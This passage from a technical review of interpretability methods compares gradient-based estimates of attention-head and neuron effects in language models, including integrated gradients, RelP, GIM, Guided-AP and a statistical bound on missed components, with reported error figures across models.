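Integrated gradients should give the true effect exactly with enough points, so Zhang and Wang treat it as the upper limit on accuracy. With ten points, however, its error on factual statements was still 32% to 64%. On the task with John and Mary in Pythia-410M, raising the number of points from 10 to 35 slightly increased the error.

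The results suggest that ten points are enough to approximate the integral. On factual statements, integrated gradients and five curvature steps had errors within half a percentage point of each other in all three models where Zhang and Wang tried both. The two methods approximate the same integral in different ways, so if both were far from it, their errors would probably differ. More likely, both are close to the integral, and the integral itself differs from the measured effect.

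This could happen if the two calculations replaced activations at different token positions, or if the rest of the model had different inputs. Both methods could also miss part of the effect if there were a very sharp jump between the sampled points, though it would have to be narrow enough to fall between them even with 35 points. The cause can't affect every head equally, because a single curvature step reduced the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M to 1.1%.

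Researchers could look for the cause of a large remaining error in a head by recording the loss at both ends of the integration path. If the integral matches the difference between those two losses but not the published effect, the integral and the published effect were calculated for different replacements. If the integral doesn't match that difference, the error comes from the integration.

The uncorrected errors of 42% to 69% on factual statements are weak evidence about the accuracy of a single gradient until someone explains the discrepancy. For Pythia-410M, integrated gradients removed less than 5 of the 68.7 percentage points of error. If the rest comes from a mismatch between the two calculations, it is not evidence about curvature. The results for John and Mary in the other four models are more trustworthy because the errors there fall to between 3% and 7%, as the theory predicts.

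### Correcting only some components

Zhang and Wang propose applying the correction only to components with a high reliability score, which compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. On the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 used 28% of the computation needed to correct every head and gave 97% of the improvement.

This saving in compute is misleading because it leaves out the work of computing the score. The score contains δᵀHδ, the only new quantity the correction needs. Once a program has computed a component's score, it can correct the estimate with a single addition, so there is no reason to leave any component uncorrected.

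The reduction in error also depends on the threshold. At 0.3, correcting only the flagged components reduced the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, far less than correcting every component did.

Selecting heads for follow-up saves computation when the follow-up takes more compute than a single curvature step. Activation patching is better than repeated curvature steps for checking individual heads, because it takes one forward pass and leaves no error, while five curvature steps for one flagged head take ten backward passes and still leave some.

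## Corrections that change the backward pass or use exact measurements

Two other approaches take much less compute than using extra gradients to correct each component separately. One changes the rules of the backward pass so that a single pass returns multipliers that differ from the ordinary gradient. The other measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to improve the remaining estimates.

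### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, borrow their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs. It works backwards one layer at a time and tries to keep the sum of the shares constant. Relevance patching (RelP) runs this backward pass instead of the ordinary one. If ρ is the vector it returns at an activation, the estimate is

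(a′ − a)·ρ,

where a and a′ are the activation's values on the two prompts. This is attribution patching with ρ in place of the gradient g, and it takes the same number of passes.

| Step | Ordinary gradient | RelP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization | includes the change in scale | treats the scale as constant |
| GELU or SiLU | slope f′(x) | ratio f(x)/x |
| Attention | passes through values and attention weights | treats the attention weights as constant |
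| Product of two factors in a gated MLP | passes fully through both factors | halves the result |

The changed rules are more accurate than the gradient for some large perturbations. Treating the normalization scale as constant, as Nanda suggests, is exact when the final vector is replaced by one of the same length. In the earlier example, where the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" goes from 3 to −3, this method gives the true change of −6, while the gradient gives −3.

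The rule for GELU uses the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve at the neuron's original input, which is exact when the replacement brings that input to zero. Halving the gradient through a product is also exact when the replacement brings both factors to zero. For example, if one input x feeds both factors, the product is x², and replacing x = 3 with zero lowers it by 9. The gradient predicts a fall of 18, which halving corrects to 9.

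For other replacements, these rules can be less accurate than the gradient. If x rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 8. The gradient predicts a rise of 4, and half the gradient predicts only 2. Doubling the length of the final vector doesn't change the output. The gradient predicts this correctly, but holding the scale constant would give an estimated change of 3 in the "Mary" example. Because ρ is not the gradient of the output measure, the Taylor expansion no longer guarantees that the relative error approaches zero as the perturbation shrinks.

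Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 prompt pairs from the task with John and Mary, with the names' roles swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They compared estimated and measured changes in logit difference for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs in eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two of Pythia, two of Qwen2, and Gemma-2-2B. RelP improved on the ordinary gradient most for the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation was 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with the ordinary gradient.

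A few very bad estimates could produce a correlation as low as 0.006. The first MLP layer may be responsible, since its estimates are poor in GPT-2 Small and RelP matched activation patching much better there. The constant scale probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because removing normalization from GPT-2 didn't significantly improve attribution patching.

The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, possibly because treating attention weights as constants blocks every gradient path through later queries and keys. A head that influences the answer only by changing where later heads attend would therefore get a score of zero, however large its true effect.

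RelP also found circuits of autoencoder latents for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which recovered about as much of the model's performance as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. However, using RelP on a new architecture requires choosing a suitable rule for each kind of layer.

### Redundant attention and GIM

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) presents Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that also holds the normalization scale constant and halves the gradient at products. GIM keeps the gradient through the attention weights, because blocking it can discard crucial information, but changes how the gradient passes through softmax.

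The change addresses redundancy between token positions. Suppose a head gives two positions weights of 0.5 each, and their value vectors are identical. If only one position's attention score falls, softmax moves the lost weight to the other position and the head's output stays the same, so both scores must fall for the output to change.

The gradient shows the same compensation. If wⱼ is the attention weight on position j and gⱼ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the position's score is

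wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ).

When all the positions with substantial weights have similar values of g, the differences are close to zero and so is the gradient. GIM recomputes the attention weights for the backward pass after dividing the scores by a temperature of 2. This flattens the weights, so positions with different values of g get more weight and the gradient doesn't vanish.

Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The table shows how the head's output changes when one or both of the high scores fall to 0.

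| Change | True effect | Sum of ordinary estimates | Sum of estimates with flattened weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score falls | −0.009 | −0.018 | −0.119 |
| Both scores fall | −0.324 | −0.036 | −0.237 |

An implementation that also divides the gradient by the temperature would halve the values in the last column. With or without that division, GIM is closer than the ordinary gradient to the joint effect and further from the effect of changing one score alone. The ordinary gradient's small value is appropriate for predicting activation patching of a single score, because that effect is also small.

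Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the joint effect of changing interacting attention scores. They found redundant attention in every input they tested, and GIM's estimates were closer than those from ordinary gradients to the measured effect of removing the two largest scores together. They acknowledge that GIM assumes every perturbation changes all the interacting scores, which may be false.

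### Accurate estimates and good circuits

GIM found better circuits than the other methods on the *MIB* benchmark. Its average score for recovered performance was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain EAP. It scored highest in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task. On the benchmark's other measure, which uses the absolute values of the estimates, it did about as well as EAP-IG.

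The exception was GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary, where ranking connections by their exact individual effects scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, however, exact effects scored only 1.21 on the same task, compared with 2.02 for GIM, and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 2.47 for GIM. Ranking connections by their exact individual effects can therefore produce a worse circuit than ranking them by an estimate that accounts for redundancy.

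Zhang and Wang tested GIM on individual attention heads and found that its top-5 relative error was significantly higher than attribution patching's in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the task with John and Mary, GIM raised the error in all five models, including from 18.1% to 54.7% in GPT-2 Small and from 19.8% to 30.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. The exception was the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, where GIM lowered the error from 44.1% to 41.4% but found slightly fewer of the true top five heads.

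They don't take this as evidence against using GIM to find circuits, because it wasn't designed to predict individual effects. They mention only the softmax change when describing the test, so it's unclear whether the results apply to all three changes together. That matters because the softmax change contributed least when Edin and colleagues used GIM to rank input tokens. For Gemma-2-2B on a question-answering dataset, the full method scored 0.59 on a measure of how much the highest-ranked tokens affected the prediction. The score fell to 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the constant scale and 0.09 without the halving.

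In a separate comparison by Zhang and Wang, however, GIM reduced the median error over all attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, slightly below the 2.9% from the query-key fix with GradDrop. Most heads have small effects, so GIM could lower the median error while worsening the estimates for the most important heads.

### Choosing neurons for steering

In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used rules like RelP's to choose neurons for steering. A neuron here is a single entry of an attention head's output at the last token position. To make a model perform a task without examples, they calculated how much each neuron's average activation changes when the prompt includes ten worked examples. They multiplied this change by the modified gradient of the correct answer's logit, averaged over prompts without examples, and chose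 the neurons with the largest predicted increases in that logit.

Some of these predictions were wrong even about the direction of the effect. On English-to-French translation with Llama 3.2 3B, Ernst and colleagues sampled neurons from the 16 with the largest predicted increases and found that some lowered the average logit on 100 test prompts. The logit also changed nonlinearly with intervention strength, and neurons in different layers affected each other's influence. Choosing only the largest estimates makes errors like these more likely, because neurons with overestimated effects are more likely to be selected.

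The method therefore uses the estimates only as a starting point. An optimiser takes up to 50 steps, adjusting both the choice of neurons and the strength of each intervention while the others are in place. After refinement, changing 1 to 64 neurons was usually enough to make the model perform the task. The interventions outperformed vectors that shift many neurons at once, and often matched the effect of ten examples in the prompt.

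### Correcting estimates with a small sample

The second approach leaves the gradient unchanged. Guided-AP, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, uses the fact that each exact measurement also reveals the error in the corresponding estimate. If many components have similar errors, a few measurements can correct the estimates for unmeasured components.

For the neurons of one MLP layer on a single prompt, the method has four steps:

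1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the absolute size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure eight random neurons from each group exactly.
3. Find the median error of these 64 estimates (true effect minus estimate) and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Use the other 192 of the 256 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

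The median prevents a few large errors from distorting the correction. Suppose five errors are 0.002, 0.003, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.050. Their median is 0.003 and their mean is 0.0124. Adding the median to each estimate reduces the total absolute error from 0.062 to 0.049, but adding the mean raises it to 0.075.

The main baseline uses the same running time to measure the effects with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's mean absolute error was 17% lower than this baseline's on the task with John and Mary, 26% lower on factual statements and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. The reductions were between 11% and 24% in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

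The table compares the methods on a smaller set of prompts for Gemma-2-9B. Errors are relative, and times are in seconds per layer. The curvature correction and integrated gradients cover only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error, John and Mary | Time | Error, factual statements | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
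| One curvature step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points | 1.31% | 147.1 | 1.76% | 146.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 | 0% | 53.4 |

Most of the error remains even when the 256 largest estimates are nearly exact, so it must be spread over thousands of neurons with smaller estimates. Guided-AP reduces this part of the error. But the original estimates were already accurate to within 2%, and the ten largest effects were almost always easy to find with or without the correction. Adding the same number to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron also doesn't change their order, unless they are ranked by absolute size. The method is therefore more useful for measuring effects than for filtering components.

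Guided-AP's speed advantage depends on the required accuracy. To reach 1% error on the task with John and Mary, the baseline needed 2,416 measurements and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject-verb agreement, the baseline needed 32 measurements and was faster than Guided-AP. On factual statements, Guided-AP didn't reach 1% error.

The correction works only if the sample is representative and most of the errors have the same sign. Taking the median error from the 256 largest estimates instead of from a representative sample increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On the task with John and Mary in Gemma-2-9B, it almost doubled the error compared with making no shift.

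It's not clear why so many neurons have errors of the same sign. Curvature and numerical rounding are both possible causes. Every measured effect subtracts the same unperturbed output, so a rounding error in that output shifts all the measured effects equally. Zhang and colleagues repeated the last step of the model's calculation at higher precision, for both the sample and the reference effects, and the reductions for Gemma-2-9B were still 16% to 25%. So rounding in that step can't explain most of the improvement, but this check didn't remove rounding errors from earlier layers.

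### Error profiles across prompts

Errors also recur from one prompt to another. Zhang and colleagues split the calibration prompts into two halves and compared each attention head's errors between the halves. The correlations were about 0.8 for factual statements, 0.7 for the task with John and Mary, and 0.6 for subject-verb agreement. A head's past errors can therefore help correct its estimates on new prompts of the same task.

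They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each combination of model and task. To estimate a head's average effect over new prompts, they averaged its ordinary estimates and added its mean error from the calibration prompts. For heads they had not measured, they used the ordinary average alone. The method needed no exact measurements on the new prompts.

For factual statements, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so much of the original error must have come from a small group of them. Estimating the average effects from the same 1,600 measurements alone gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using the measurements to correct the estimates.

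The same correction increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the task with John and Mary, probably because Zhang and colleagues measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's error is −0.2 on those prompts, which are a tenth of the total, and zero on the others. Its average error is −0.02, but the measured average is −0.2, so subtracting it leaves an error of 0.18. A correction to an average helps only if it has the right sign and is less than twice as large as the actual average error.

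Error profiles can also guide the choice of heads to measure on each new prompt. This requires knowing the usual size of a head's error but not its sign. If a head's error is 0.1 on half the prompts and −0.1 on the others, the best average correction is zero, but measuring the head exactly removes an error of size 0.1 on every prompt. The baseline again measured the heads with the largest estimates, using the same total compute. With 16 measurements per prompt over a projected 10,000 prompts, choosing heads by their error profiles reduced the error by 12% for Qwen3-8B on the task with John and Mary. It increased the error by 29% for Qwen2.5-7B on that task and by about 20% for both models on factual statements.

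Curvature can replace exact measurements in the calibration. Zhang and colleagues estimated curvature with the random-sign method from the previous section, using eight repetitions per calibration prompt. This correction reduced the error of average effects on factual statements by 46%, less than exact measurements did. However, it slightly improved the Qwen2.5-7B averages that exact measurements had made worse. In their setup, one curvature calculation took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

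All these methods require calibration before they save anything. Correcting the averages, where it helped, was projected to become worthwhile after 500 to 2,700 prompts, and choosing measurements from error profiles after 900 to 24,000. For analyses with fewer prompts, it was usually better to measure the changes with the largest estimated effects.

### Checking for missed components

Most of the methods above would never measure an important component if its estimate were near zero. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check that puts an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be. It replaces many random subsets of components, as in the group method described earlier, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component to the average effect of those that don't.

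If the components' effects are additive, the difference between these averages estimates the component's own effect, because every other component appears equally often in both averages. A t-test then measures how strong the evidence is that the true effect is below a given threshold. The bound is the lowest threshold that meets a chosen confidence level, such as 99%, for every unmeasured component.

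The precision depends on the number of subsets, m. If the effects cⱼ of the other components add up, the standard error of the difference is approximately

√(Σⱼ cⱼ² / m).

Suppose the subsets come from 10,000 unmeasured components with effects of 0.001 nats each. With 1,000 subsets, the standard error is 0.003 nats. The largest difference among 10,000 components would be about four standard errors by chance, so the 99% bound would be roughly 0.02 nats. Measuring the subsets takes a tenth of the forward passes needed to measure every component, but it can only rule out effects larger than about 20 times the typical size.

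The check's main weakness is that it assumes effects are additive. Pairwise interactions shift the estimated effect by their sum times p, the probability of including each component. With p = 0.01, a component with a true effect of 0.05 nats and interactions that total −5 nats would show no difference on average, so the check could wrongly rule out its effect. Lowering p reduces this bias, but each component then appears in fewer subsets, which makes the t-test less reliable unless the number of subsets also increases.
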